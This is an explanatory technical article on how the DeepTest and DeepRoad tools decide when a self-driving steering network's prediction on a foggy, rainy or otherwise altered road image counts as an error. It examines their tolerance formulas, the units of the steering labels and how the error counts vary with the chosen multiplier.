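# Steering tolerance rules in DeepTest and DeepRoad

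## What were DeepTest and DeepRoad testing, and why did they need a tolerance?

DeepTest and DeepRoad are software-testing tools for neural networks that steer cars. Both alter photographs of a road to make the scene look foggy, wet, snowy or blurred, then count how often the network gives a steering angle that is too far off. Both teams counted thousands of these errors. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest and presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2018. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented DeepRoad at the Automated Software Engineering conference that September. DeepRoad replaced DeepTest's image filters with a generative network that adds snow and rain to the scene.

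Those totals depend on a number that the testers chose. A steering network outputs an angle, which nearly always shifts a little when the image changes, so the testers have to decide how much deviation counts as an error. DeepTest ties this tolerance to the network's average error on the unaltered images, while DeepRoad uses a fixed number of degrees. A tolerance is needed because of the kind of network under test and the data that was available to check it.

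### From camera image to steering angle

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a self-driving car can use a neural network. The network can label what is in an image and leave the driving to separate control software, or it can turn the image into a driving command itself. DeepTest and DeepRoad both tested networks of the second kind. Those networks output only a steering angle and did not control the brakes or the accelerator.

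The approach goes back to 1989, but its modern form dates from 2016, when the chip maker NVIDIA published a convolutional network that could follow a highway lane. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image to pick out edges and shapes. NVIDIA's was tiny, with about 250 thousand parameters according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019).

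Such a network learns from recorded driving. A person drives a car with a camera behind the windshield while the car logs the steering angle. The angle logged at the moment of each video frame is that frame's label. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the labels.

Both teams took their recordings and networks from Udacity's Challenge 2, which asked entrants to predict the steering angle from the images. It was one of the open competitions that Udacity, an online education company, ran to develop an open-source self-driving car. Du and colleagues count 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. The training frames come from five drives totaling about 28 minutes, which cover two-lane road with tight turns and deep shadows, some divided highway, and some traffic. Three cameras filmed at once, which probably explains why Zhang and colleagues list only 33,805 training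 frames.

Zhang and colleagues also list the weather as sunny throughout, and Ul Haq and colleagues found only sunny weather in the Udacity test data. A network could therefore do very well in the competition without anyone learning how it handles rain. DeepTest and DeepRoad were both meant to fill that gap.

They tested five entries between them, with only Chauffeur in common.

| Network | Tool | How it works | Place in the challenge |
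|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | DeepTest | Three convolutional networks feed one final layer; the input is the difference between consecutive frames | 2nd |
| Chauffeur | DeepTest and DeepRoad | A convolutional network extracts features; a recurrent network, which carries memory from frame to frame, predicts the angle from the previous 100 frames | 3rd |
| Epoch | DeepTest | One convolutional network | 6th |
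| Autumn | DeepRoad | Computes the apparent motion between frames and feeds it to a convolutional network | Above Rwightman |
| Rwightman | DeepRoad | Design not public | Below Autumn and Chauffeur |

Both groups chose entries for convenience. Tian and colleagues chose entries that ran on Keras, the software library their prototype supported, and had to train Epoch themselves because Epoch's developers had not released a trained copy. Zhang and colleagues chose entries whose trained copies anyone could download, and they tested Rwightman as a black box.

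None of these networks is large, even by the standards of the time. Epoch has 2,500 neurons. Zhang and colleagues call the models "quite simple" and the dataset relatively small, and they expect that a more complicated network trained on enough data would show far fewer inconsistencies. Driving models are also now given a broader task. In Waymo's end-to-end driving challenge, entrants use eight camera views covering the full circle around the car, with twelve seconds of history, to predict a path over the following seconds. DeepTest and DeepRoad tested small competition entries that predict a single angle, so the counts they report do not apply to cars on the road today.

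### Scoring a network against the driver

Challenge 2 ranked its entries by root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of mean squared error (MSE). Both measures appear often below, so here is the calculation on four invented frames, with angles in degrees and left turns positive.

| Frame | Label | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
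| 3 | −6 | −7 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 |

The squared errors add up to 36. Dividing by the four frames gives an MSE of 9, and the square root of that is an RMSE of 3. In symbols, with *y* for the label, *ŷ* for the prediction and *n* for the number of frames:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*y* − *ŷ*)²  and  RMSE = √MSE

The MSE is in squared degrees, which are hard to picture, so the RMSE takes the square root to get back to degrees. Squaring also gives large misses extra weight. Frame 4 alone contributes 25 of the 36, and the RMSE of 3 is higher than the average miss of 2.5.

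The errors for the real networks are small decimals because the competition did not score in degrees. According to Tian and colleagues, steering angles in the data reach at most 25 degrees to either side and are scaled by 1/25, so predictions fall between −1 and 1. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) reports an RMSE of 0.0512 for Komanda, the winning entry, and 0.056 for Rambo. One of the networks that Du and colleagues trained had an RMSE of 0.19 on their own validation frames, which they describe as not much better than predicting zero every time.

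The score measures distance from what one driver did on one day. Another competent driver would have steered slightly differently on nearly every frame.

### How the two tools make their images

Tian and colleagues start from an unaltered frame, called a seed image, and apply ordinary image processing. Changing the brightness adds a constant to every pixel, and changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by a factor. Four other changes are affine, meaning they keep straight lines straight. They shift the image by 10 to 100 pixels along each axis, enlarge it, slant it, or rotate it by 3 to 30 degrees, which imitates a change in the camera's position or direction. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and for fog and rain the team layered Adobe Photoshop filters. Seven of these changes at ten settings each turned 1,000 seed images into 70,000 test images. DeepTest reports such simple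 transformations separately from composite ones, which include rain, fog and images produced by a guided search. The search applies randomly chosen pairs of changes to a seed image and keeps the result only if it activates neurons that earlier images had not, on the theory that a test that exercises more of the network is more likely to expose a fault.

Zhang and colleagues thought many of these pictures unconvincing. They point out that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in, whereas real fog thickens with distance, and that its rain is a set of lines drawn over a dry scene. If a steering network fails on such a picture, the cause may be the picture's lack of realism. They instead used UNIT, an existing generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each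 improves by training against the other. UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. One encoder compresses a sunny frame into a code for its content, such as the road and trees, and the snow generator uses that code to produce a snowy version of the frame. Training does not require pictures of the same stretch of road in both kinds of weather, and no such pairs existed. The team used sunny frames from Udacity and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and heavy rain from YouTube videos, after manually removing frames in which windshield wipers crossed the view.

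The generator's images look much more like real weather than those made with a Photoshop filter. But DeepRoad concedes that nobody controls what the generator keeps, so a tree or a car can vanish from the scene. The filter is crude, but the tester knows exactly how it changed the image.

### Nobody recorded the right answer

Either way, the foggy image has no label of its own, because no one drove through that scene in fog. The seed image does have a label, but it records how the driver steered without fog.

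A test oracle is a means of telling whether a program's output is correct, and software testers call the lack of one the oracle problem. In *PSALM*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) distinguish cases where there is no way to work out the correct output from cases where there is a way but it takes too many resources. Steering involves both to some degree. Hiring experienced drivers to judge 70,000 altered frames would be expensive, and the drivers would not fully agree. Writing a specification of the correct behavior is no easier because, as Tian and colleagues observe, that amounts to recreating the logic of a human driver.

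Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the way around this problem in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. If the program returns a distance of 34, checking that no shorter route exists is hard on a large map. But a tester can run the program again from the destination to the start. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

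A required relation of this kind between the outputs for related inputs is a metamorphic relation. The textbook case is the sine function. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes a program that gives 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees. Few people could say whether that is right. Everyone who has met the function knows, however, that it repeats every 360 degrees:

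sin(*x*) = sin(*x* + 360°)

So the program must also return 0.4695 for 388 degrees. A second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), requires it to return −0.4695 for −28 degrees. Zhang and colleagues write the general pattern as *p*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*p*(*x*)), which means that if the input of program *p* changes in a known way *f*, the output must change in a known way *g*. When *f* adds 360 degrees, *g* leaves the output unchanged.

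The steering relation has the same structure. The program is the network, *f* adds fog or blur to the image, and *g* again does nothing, because the road still bends in the same place. In its strictest form, the relation requires the network to give exactly the same angle for the altered image as for the seed image.

Unlike the repetition of the sine, which is a theorem, the idea that fog should leave the steering angle unchanged is a judgement about driving. That judgement is sensible for fog but not for some of DeepTest's other changes. Tian and colleagues say that the correct angle for an image rotated by 30 degrees is hard to define without knowing what the image contains. DeepTest also keeps the angle the same when an image is shifted sideways, whereas Du and colleagues, who shifted images to get more training data, treated the result as a view from a different position on the road and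 corrected the angle to match.

The other difference is that a program can pass the test and still be wrong. A program that returns zero for every angle satisfies both sine relations. Similarly, a network that always steers straight ahead would never violate the strict steering relation, but it would leave the road at the first bend. The relation only detects networks whose output changes when it should not.

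### Why exact equality does not work

Even if fog should make no difference to the steering angle, requiring identical angles does not work. Earlier work had applied metamorphic testing to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Exact equality is a natural requirement there because the category either changes or it does not. A steering network outputs a continuous number, which will almost certainly change at least slightly when the pixels do. Under a rule of exact equality, practically every test image would fail, and the tester would learn nothing from the failures.

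Requiring identical steering angles would also be wrong about driving, because a lane is wider than a car and a driver can safely take the same bend at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a tight relation produces false positives (alarms over harmless changes) and a permissive one produces false negatives (real faults that go unreported).

Suppose a network predicts a steering angle of 4 degrees for a seed image, 4.2 degrees when the image is blurred and 12 degrees when it is foggy. A test that requires exact equality flags both altered images, and the first alarm is surely false. An allowance of 10 degrees flags neither, so if 12 degrees would put the car across the center line, the test misses the kind of error it was meant to catch. An allowance of 1 degree separates the two cases, but only because this example has a wide gap between the two deviations,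 whereas real deviations come in every size between.

How far a steering angle can deviate and still be harmless depends on the car's speed, the width of the lane, the sharpness of the bend and whether the network corrects itself a moment later. DeepTest and DeepRoad can't determine this from stored images. Both do what Ul Haq and colleagues call offline testing, in which the network predicts an angle for each frame and its prediction has no effect on the next frame. Because no car moves, the tests can't show whether it would leave its lane. The tester has to use a tolerance on the angle as a substitute for a direct measure of safety, and has to base that tolerance on something other than the images.

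The first version of *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) called requiring the steering angle to stay the same "too strong to be practical", since a small change may still be safe. It instead accepted any difference within an error bound and cited DeepTest as the precedent, although DeepTest's bound has quite a different form.

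## How does DeepTest decide that a steering prediction is wrong?

DeepTest compares the network's prediction on an altered image with the human driver's recorded angle for the original frame. If the squared difference is larger than a chosen multiple of the network's average squared error on unaltered images, DeepTest counts the altered image as a violation, which the paper calls an erroneous behavior. Simple transformations such as blur and rotation must also pass a second check meant to remove those that change the correct angle.

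### The calculation

The tester first computes the network's MSE on *n* unaltered test images:

MSE_orig = (1/*n*) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)²

The tester then alters one of the images, runs the network on the result, and checks the new prediction against Equation 2 of the paper:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

The symbols are:

- θ̂ᵢ is the label of seed image *i*.
- θₒᵢ is the network's prediction on that seed image.
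- θₜᵢ is its prediction on the same image after transformation *t*.
- λ is the multiplier, which the tester chooses.

If the left side is larger than the right, the altered image is a violation. The hat is easy to misread because Tian and colleagues put it on the human label, while statisticians usually put it on an estimate, as in the *ŷ* of the RMSE formula above.

The four invented frames from the RMSE example show how the rule works. That network had an MSE of 9 squared degrees, so with λ set to 5 the largest acceptable squared error is 45, which is a miss of about 6.7 degrees. Suppose the tester adds fog to all four frames and gets these predictions:

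| Frame | Label | Prediction on seed image | Prediction in fog | Change in prediction | Squared error against label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 81 | Violation |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 36 | Accepted |
| 3 | −6 | −7 | −5 | 2 | 1 | Accepted |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 49 | Violation |

Tian and colleagues got this rule by loosening the strict relation, which requires identical angles, because a network's predictions differ slightly but noticeably from the labels even on unaltered images. A test that required more accuracy in fog than the network achieves in sunshine would raise many false alarms. They therefore based the tolerance on the network's error on unaltered images and left λ adjustable, so that a tester can trade false alarms against missed faults. They report results for every whole-number value of λ from 1 to 10.

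### The driver's angle is the reference

Equation 2 does not contain the prediction on the seed image, so DeepTest can accept a large change in the prediction and count a small one as a violation. In frame 2 of the table, fog moved the prediction by 9 degrees, from one side of the label to the other, and DeepTest accepts the result because it ended up within the limit, 6 degrees from the label. In frame 4, the prediction was already 5 degrees off on the seed image, so a further change of only 2 degrees took it over the limit.

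The error on an altered image is the sum of two parts:

θₜᵢ − θ̂ᵢ = (θₒᵢ − θ̂ᵢ) + (θₜᵢ − θₒᵢ)

The first part is the error the network made on the seed image, and the second is the change that the transformation caused. DeepTest's rule uses the sum, so the parts can add up, as in frame 4, or partly cancel, as in frame 2. A rule that compared the two predictions would use only the second part.

DeepTest's relaxed relation compares the prediction θₜ with the label, though the paper makes this easy to miss. It first gives a strict relation between two predictions, θ₀ and θₜ, and then says it will relax that relation, but the relaxed version has the label in place of θ₀. The Morning Paper's *DeepTest* (2018), a blog summary, describes λ as setting the acceptable deviation from the "original image set results", which sounds like a comparison between predictions.

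The mean squared error (MSE) comes from the original test images. The Morning Paper also says, incorrectly, that it comes from labelled images in the training set. Tian and colleagues drew their 1,000 seed images from the test set, and the README for their released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, labels the source recording, HMB_3, "Test dataset". A network usually fits the images it trained on better than new ones, so an MSE from the training images would probably be smaller, which would tighten the limit and produce more violations.

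### Is this still metamorphic testing?

Equation 2 is only loosely a metamorphic relation. Tian and colleagues describe metamorphic relations as holding across the outputs of several runs of a program, but the left side of Equation 2 compares the output of one run with a human label. The runs on the unaltered images contribute only their average error.

A deterministic network can fail DeepTest's rule even if the transformation leaves the image unchanged, whereas it would always pass a comparison between its two predictions, however badly it steers. The unaltered frame 4 has a squared error of 25, which exceeds the limit of 9 when λ is set to 1, so it would count as a violation under DeepTest's rule.

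The only part of the metamorphic idea that remains is the assumption that fog doesn't change the correct steering angle. This assumption lets the tester give a foggy image the same label as its seed image. The test then simply limits how far the prediction can be from that label, so "accuracy test with inherited labels" might be a clearer name.

Equation 2 requires a recorded steering angle for every seed image, so a tester with dashcam video but no steering log could not apply it. The tester could still compare a network's predictions before and after adding fog.

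In return, the rule can catch faults that comparing predictions would never catch, such as a network that always steers straight ahead. On the four invented frames, that network would have an MSE of 38 and a squared error of 100 on frame 4. DeepTest would count this error as a violation with λ at 1 or 2, but not at 3, because the network's poor steering raises the MSE and therefore the limit.

DeepTest might attribute errors to the fog that the network was already making without it. Tian and colleagues provide some evidence against this. The images that violated Equation 2 had an MSE of 0.41, while the seed images they came from had an MSE of 0.035. Selecting images with large errors guaranteed that the first number would be high, but it did not guarantee that the second would be low. On average, then, the network steered reasonably well on these scenes before the images were changed, though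 the average can hide individual cases like frame 4.

### The filter limit

Inheriting the label only makes sense if the correct angle really stays the same. For some transformations it may not, and the authors' example is the 30-degree rotation. Tian and colleagues wanted to count errors only for transformations that leave the correct angle roughly where it was, so they added a second threshold, Equation 3:

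|MSE_(trans,param) − MSE_org| ≤ ε

The first term is the network's mean squared error, again measured against the seed labels, over all the images made with one transformation at one setting, such as every seed image rotated by 3 degrees. MSE_org, spelled slightly differently here, is the error on the original images, and ε is the filter limit. If the two errors differ by more than ε, DeepTest leaves all the images made at that setting out of the count.

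Suppose that rotating the images by 3 degrees raises the invented network's MSE from 9 to 10, while rotating them by 30 degrees raises it to 60. If the filter limits the increase to 5, DeepTest keeps the 3-degree images and applies Equation 2 to each. It discards all the 30-degree images, including any on which the network actually steered badly.

Equation 2 applies to a single image, and its limit grows with the network's error. Equation 3 applies to a whole batch of images and uses a fixed limit, for which DeepTest tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. Raising λ in Equation 2 lowers the number of reported errors, while raising ε in Equation 3 increases it.

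The filter tests indirectly whether the correct angle has changed. A large rise in average error could mean that the labels no longer fit the images, or that the labels are still right and the network handles the transformation badly. Equation 3 doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it may discard some of the failures that a tester most wants to find.

That is a good reason not to apply the filter to rain and fog, and Tian and colleagues don't. They argue that rain and fog should leave the output the same as for the original image. If that is right, a large rise in error on foggy images is a network error and should be counted. The exemption may have made a real difference. In a later experiment, they report that fog raised Epoch's MSE from 0.10 to 0.18. If the printed figures are correct, that rise of 0.08 is larger than any filter limit they tried, so at that level of error the filter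 would have removed all of Epoch's foggy images.

The exemption for guided search is harder to defend. The search makes each image by applying several changes at randomly chosen settings, so there is no batch of images made in the same way whose average the tester could check. That explains why the team could not apply the filter, but it does not show that the seed labels still fit the new images. In ARiSE-Lab's code, the search picks rotations of up to about 30 degrees in either direction. It can therefore produce the same rotation that DeepTest gives as the reason for having a filter, and no later step removes it.

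### Does the released code include this step?

DeepTest's repository apparently doesn't include the code that decides whether a steering prediction is wrong. The README lists four folders and describes three, which are for reproducing the networks' scores, generating altered images and running the guided search. The fourth, "metamorphictesting", has only a link, and an archived listing of the repository's files shows no such folder. It may have been empty, or the archive may have missed it. None of the scripts in the listing applies λ or ε or counts violations, and there is no script for rain or fog.

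Much of the missing step is easy to rebuild. For each of the 70,000 images made with simple transformations, the scripts save the network's prediction and the seed image's label, which are the two numbers on the left side of Equation 2. This also fits the reading of the rule given above. For the guided search, the script for Epoch saves the label and the predictions on the altered and seed images, but the scripts for Chauffeur and Rambo save only which images they made and how many neurons those images activated. Counting violations for those two would require running the networks again.

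MSE_orig is less clearly defined. The paper describes it as an average over the original images without giving *n*, so it could cover just the seed images or all the test images. The scripts that reproduce the networks' scores use HMB_3 together with the competition's final test set. The seed images also differ between networks. The paper describes a random choice of 1,000 images, but the code takes 1,000 consecutive frames for Chauffeur and every fifth frame of a longer stretch for Epoch and Rambo. The average error could easily differ between winding and straight stretches of road, which would change the limit in Equation 2.

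The same scripts contain a more serious ambiguity. The function that scores a network, `calc_rmse`, takes the square root of the mean squared error, but the script prints the result under the label "mse". A tester who copied that number into Equation 2 as MSE_orig would get the wrong limit. The published figures may be mislabeled in the same way. If Epoch's 0.10 and 0.18 are RMSEs, fog raised its MSE by only about 0.02, and the foggy images would have passed the filter at 0.03 and above.

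The code also departs from the paper's description in how it alters some images. Rambo's input is the difference between consecutive frames, and for every simple transformation except scaling, the script alters that difference rather than the frames. This changes what the brightness test measures. If a scene becomes evenly brighter, both frames gain about the same amount and the subtraction mostly cancels it, so the change should barely affect Rambo. The script adds the extra brightness after the subtraction, which produces an input that a brighter day would not. In Chauffeur's guided search, the script goes back to the starting image before applying the second of each pair of changes, so only the second has any effect.

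## How wide is DeepTest's band in degrees?

DeepTest probably allows a prediction to miss the driver's angle by up to about 8 or about 31 degrees of steering-wheel rotation, at the multiplier of 5 that Tian and colleagues use for their main results. The front wheels turn by far less than the steering wheel. The paper's figures, as labeled, give a limit of about 14 degrees, but the paper probably mislabels both their type of error and their unit.

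### From squared error to an angle

Equation 2 limits a squared error, so the largest miss it accepts is a square root:

half-width = √(λ × MSE_orig) = √λ × RMSE_orig

DeepTest accepts predictions up to one half-width above or below the label. The band's width grows with the square root of λ, so raising λ from 1 to 4 doubles the width, and raising it from 1 to 10 makes the band 3.16 times as wide.

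Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. They describe the data as angles of up to 25 degrees to either side, divided by 25. On that description, the half-widths in degrees are:

| λ | √λ | Chauffeur | Rambo | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 19.4 | 17.7 | 25.0 |

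For Chauffeur at λ = 5, the limit on the squared error is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. Its square root is 0.548, and multiplying by 25 to undo the scaling gives 13.7 degrees. The square root is needed because 0.30 is a squared quantity, so multiplying it by 25 directly would give an incorrect 7.5 degrees.

If the driver was steering straight ahead, Chauffeur could predict anything from 13.7 degrees left to 13.7 degrees right and still pass, a band that covers more than half of the full 50-degree range. Epoch's band at λ = 10 extends 25 degrees to each side, so on a straight road no prediction within the range could fail.

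The paper defines the angle as the direction of the front wheels relative to the car. In the simplest model of a turning car, the radius of its path is the wheelbase divided by the tangent of that angle. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, which is typical for a sedan, front wheels at 13.7 degrees turn the car in a circle with a radius of about 11 metres. A car that held this error on a straight road would leave its lane almost at once, yet DeepTest would accept the prediction. It would be surprising if such a lenient test still found thousands of violations in networks that placed so well in the competition.

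### The MSE values look like RMSEs

The scoring scripts in ARiSE-Lab's code print an RMSE under the label "mse". If the published values came from those scripts, the networks were much more accurate than they appear in the paper, because an RMSE of 0.06 is an MSE of 0.0036.

The competition's scores support this explanation. Tian and colleagues list a "Reported MSE" for each network next to the value they measured themselves. The reported values agree with the competition's RMSE scores, where those can be found or inferred elsewhere:

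| Network | "Reported MSE" in DeepTest | RMSE in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.06 | 0.056, according to Oinar and Kim |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 0.058, according to Ul Haq and colleagues |
| Epoch | 0.08 | Between 0.071 and 0.112, inferred from Du and colleagues |

The range for Epoch is based on its sixth-place finish. Du and colleagues compared their own networks with the final leaderboard and found that an RMSE of 0.0709 would have placed fourth and an RMSE of 0.1123 would have placed tenth, so Epoch's RMSE should lie between the two.

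Du and colleagues also scored a baseline that predicts a steering angle of zero for every frame. Its RMSE on the competition's test frames was 0.2076, which is an MSE of 0.043. If Rambo and Chauffeur really had MSEs of 0.06, two of the top three entries would have done worse than this baseline, so the reported values are almost certainly not MSEs.

The evidence about the team's own measurements is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. Ul Haq and colleagues reran Chauffeur and got an RMSE of 0.092, noticeably worse than its competition score, and attributed the difference to software versions. That is still an MSE of only 0.0085, about a seventh of the 0.06 in DeepTest. If Epoch's 0.10 is an MSE, it is worse than never steering would score on any of the three sets of frames that Du and colleagues used. DeepTest's measurements include another recording, HMB_3, on which never steering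 might score differently, but it would have to score much worse to make 0.10 respectable.

Other figures in the paper also make more sense as RMSEs. Tian and colleagues report Epoch's error as 0.18 in fog and 0.13 in rain. If these are RMSEs, Epoch steers worse in bad weather but still somewhat better than a network that always predicts zero. If 0.18 were an MSE, the RMSE would be 0.42, twice that of always predicting zero. Similarly, the error of 0.035 on the seed images behind the violations indicates good steering only if it is an RMSE. As an MSE, it would be barely better than the 0.043 for always predicting zero.

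### Steering wheel or front wheels?

The steering wheel turns much further than the front wheels, and the steering ratio relates the two angles. At 15 to 1, a common ratio for a passenger car, turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees turns the front wheels by 2. According to the documentation for Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving software, the ratio may vary with the angle, so an accurate conversion requires an accurate model of the ratio.

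Tian and colleagues define the steering angle at the front wheels, but their code uses the angle of the steering wheel. The script that extracts labels from the HMB_3 recording copies a field called `steering_wheel_angle` into the label file without dividing by 25 or by a steering ratio. The recording uses message formats from the Robot Operating System (ROS). The ROS format *SteeringReport* defines that field in radians and also contains the `speed` field that the script reads. It is part of *dbw_ford_msgs*, a ROS package for controlling the Lincoln MKZ, the model of car that Udacity used.

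One radian is 57.3 degrees, so a label of 0.1 means the driver had turned the steering wheel by 5.7 degrees. The competition's labels are almost certainly in radians too. The scoring scripts average both sets of frames together without converting either, which would make no sense if the units differed.

Chauffeur's script divides the network's output by 16, not 25, before comparing it with the label. This presumably reverses a scaling that Chauffeur's developers applied during training. Although 16 looks like a steering ratio, the division can't be converting a steering-wheel angle into a front-wheel angle, because the result has to match the unconverted label.

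The size of the labels also suggests that they are in radians at the steering wheel. On Du and colleagues' training frames, a predictor that always outputs zero has an RMSE of 0.2716, which is the typical size of a label, with sharp turns weighted more heavily. If DeepTest's description is right, that is 6.8 degrees at the front wheels, which would turn the car in a circle with a radius of about 24 metres. That is a street-corner turn, too tight to be typical of drives that included long stretches of divided highway. If the labels are in radians at the steering wheel, the same value is 15.6 degrees. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the front wheels then turn by about 1 degree and the radius is about 155 metres, which is much more plausible.

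Du and colleagues describe the labels differently, as one divided by the turning radius in metres. NVIDIA recorded steering that way for its own network. That description can't be right for these labels, because a typical label of 0.2716 would mean a turning radius of 3.7 metres, which is too tight for an ordinary sedan.

It isn't clear where the 25 degrees came from. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted the figure from Tian and colleagues and say they could not find the unit stated anywhere else. One possible source is Udacity's driving simulator, which is separate from the competition's recordings. *Algorithms of Real-Time Navigation and Control of Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2022) reports steering values from the simulator ranging from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.204. The recorded labels have a similar spread, so someone who confused the two scales would not have noticed from the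 size of the numbers.

### Four readings of 0.06

The two doubts leave four ways to convert Chauffeur's 0.06 into a half-width at λ = 5. The last two columns assume a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres. The circle is the path a car would follow if it held the largest accepted error on a straight road.

| Unit of the labels | Type of error | Half-width | Same error at the front wheels | Radius of the circle |
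|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-wheel angle divided by 25 degrees | MSE | 13.7° | 13.7° | 11 m |
| Front-wheel angle divided by 25 degrees | RMSE | 3.4° | 3.4° | 48 m |
| Steering-wheel angle in radians | MSE | 31° | 2.1° | 77 m |
| Steering-wheel angle in radians | RMSE | 7.7° | 0.5° | 310 m |

The 31-degree band is stricter than the 3.4-degree band. It allows the car less of a swerve because the 31 degrees are measured at the steering wheel.

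The evidence on units makes the two front-wheel readings unlikely. Under the other two, the band extends either 7.7 or 31 degrees on each side. The smaller figure is right if Tian and colleagues applied Equation 2 as written, squaring Chauffeur's RMSE of 0.06 to get an MSE of 0.0036. But they may have copied the 0.06 from the script's output and used it as the MSE, which would give 31 degrees.

### Which number went into Equation 2?

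The filter limits suggest that DeepTest used the printed numbers without squaring them. Equation 3's limits of 0.01 to 0.05 are sensible for an error of 0.06, since Chauffeur's error could rise to 0.07 under the strictest limit and 0.11 under the loosest. But they barely constrain the error if it starts from a true MSE of 0.0036. The strictest limit would let it nearly quadruple, and the loosest would let it reach 0.054, which is higher than the error from never steering on the competition's test frames.

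The size of the violations supports the same conclusion. With λ at 5 and a filter limit of 0.03, DeepTest reports 330 violations from simple transformations. Of these, 185 are still violations at λ = 6, 89 at λ = 7 and 3 at λ = 10. This decline implies that the average violation at λ = 5 has a squared error of roughly six to seven times MSE_orig. Tian and colleagues give the MSE of the violating images as 0.41. Dividing this by six or seven gives an MSE_orig of 0.06 to 0.07, which is close to the printed values and far from 0.0036.

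This match could be a coincidence. The paper does not give the λ used to get 0.41, and that number may be a mislabeled RMSE. It also covers violations before filtering, so it may include heavily distorted images with much larger errors than those in the filtered counts.

Supposing that the team used RMSEs as MSEs throughout also raises a problem. With a filter limit of 0.01, Chauffeur's RMSE on any batch of altered images that passed could be at most 0.07, so its mean squared error could be at most 0.0049. A violation at λ = 1 needs a squared error above 0.06. Even if all the other images had no error, at most about 8 percent of Chauffeur's 70,000 images, or about 5,700, could be violations. The same calculation gives limits of about 5,000 for Rambo and 8,500 for Epoch, for a total of about 19,200.

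The 15,666 violations DeepTest reports at this setting have more squared error in total than the filter would have let through. Of these, 4,066 have at least twice the minimum squared error for a violation, 1,396 have at least three times the minimum, and a few have more than eight times. The total is therefore at least that of 21,800 minimum-size violations, and rounding in the published values could raise the filter's limit of 19,200 by only about 1,000.

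The team therefore can't have used the published values as MSEs in Equation 2 and also compared RMSEs in the filter. They could have used the published values in Equation 2 and true MSEs in the filter, though that would be an odd mixture. They could have calculated MSE_orig from the seed images alone, in which case the published values may not be the ones they used. Or they may have applied both equations correctly, with filter limits much looser than they look.

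The published material does not show whether Chauffeur's half-width at λ = 5 was 7.7 or 31 degrees at the steering wheel. A tester could probably find out by rerunning the released scripts and counting the violations under each of the two possible limits on the squared error. The limits differ by a factor of about 17, so the counts should differ widely, and only one limit is likely to match the published counts closely.

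## How much do DeepTest's error counts change with the multiplier?

Raising the multiplier λ from 1 to 10 cuts DeepTest's error count from 39,690 to 3,464 on the same networks and altered images. Tian and colleagues published a total of 6,339, which is the count at λ = 5 with a filter limit of 0.03. Violations on blurred, brightened or shifted images almost disappear as λ rises. In fog, nearly a third of the violations remain at λ = 10, and most of those come from one network.

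### The counts from λ = 1 to λ = 10

Tian and colleagues list the number of violations at each whole-number λ, summed over Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Here are five of the ten rows, with the filter limit for simple transformations set to 0.03. The paper gives a total only for λ = 5, and the other totals are sums of its columns.

| λ | Simple transformations | Rain | Fog | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
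| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 | 3,464 |

The total at λ = 1 is more than six times the published total, and the total at λ = 10 is a little over half that total. The width of the band changes much less, because it grows with the square root of λ. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 5 makes the band 2.24 times as wide and removes 84 percent of the violations.

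The networks' main weakness also appears to change with λ. At λ = 1, simple transformations account for 59 percent of the violations, so a tester would conclude that these networks mainly have trouble with shifted, rotated or brightened images. At λ = 5, simple transformations account for 5 percent and fog for 70 percent. At λ = 10, fog accounts for 81 percent.

DeepTest's tables are a better source for checking these numbers than its text. The text swaps the counts for rain and fog, listing 4,448 violations for rain and 741 for fog. It also gives 821 for guided search where the tables give 820, and only 820 fits the published total.

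### Near misses and large misses

The counts fall at different rates because the violations differ in size. An image that counts as a violation at λ = 1 but not at λ = 2 has a squared error between one and two times MSE_orig. Subtracting one row of the table from another therefore gives the number of violations in that size range. The percentages below are shares of each column's violations at λ = 1.

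| Squared error, as a multiple of MSE_orig | Simple transformations | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 71% | 57% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 to 5 | 28% | 31% | 23% | 18% |
| 5 to 10 | 1.4% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| More than 10 | 0.01% | 1% | 31% | 52% |

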